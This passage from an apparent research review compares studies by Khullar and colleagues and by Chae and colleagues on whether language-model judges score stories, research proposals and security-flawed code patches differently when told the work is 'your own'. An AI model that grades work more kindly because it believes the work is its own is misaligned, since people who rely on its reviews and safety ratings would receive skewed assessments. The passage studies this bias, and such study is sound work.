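The effect on story sets would be about 0.7 points on Khullar and colleagues' scale, which they would probably have noticed. The effect on research proposals would be about 0.2 points, well within the differences they treated as small. Chae and colleagues could detect an effect that small because each judge rated the same work many times under both labels. So the two studies disagree less about the size of the effect than their conclusions suggest.

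The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. The gap of 0.43 is between two labels that pushed scores in opposite directions. Compared with no label, "your own" added only about 0.15 points, equivalent to roughly a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. A study that mainly compared "you wrote this" with an unlabelled baseline could easily miss an effect of that size. Khullar and colleagues also tried introductions such as "judge this fairly", which made little difference.

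The task may explain the rest. Every patch in the code test contained a real security flaw, so a judge could base its rating on something visible in the code. Nobody can check whether twenty sentences would make an original story, so a judge may rely more on the label. Guey and Bougault's small pilot, in which a label made almost no difference to whether models accepted edits, also used requirements that a program could check. The story scores support this explanation only weakly. Coherence, which a judge can assess by looking for contradictions, moved the least, but the score for whether a story was worth telling, which is a matter of taste, moved only slightly more.

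The direction of the label's effect may also depend on what the judge is asked to rate. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own made it seem more novel but less feasible, so the same label might make code seem cleverer without making it seem safer. Khullar and colleagues asked about risk in their label test, and a label that had no effect on risk ratings might still have changed ratings of quality.

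The studies also used different models. Most of Chae and colleagues' judges date from 2026 and are newer than any that Khullar and colleagues tested, and newer models may respond more strongly to statements about authorship. To test this, the same judges would have to rate both the code and the story sets on one scale, with each set labelled "your own", labelled "another language model" and left unlabelled.
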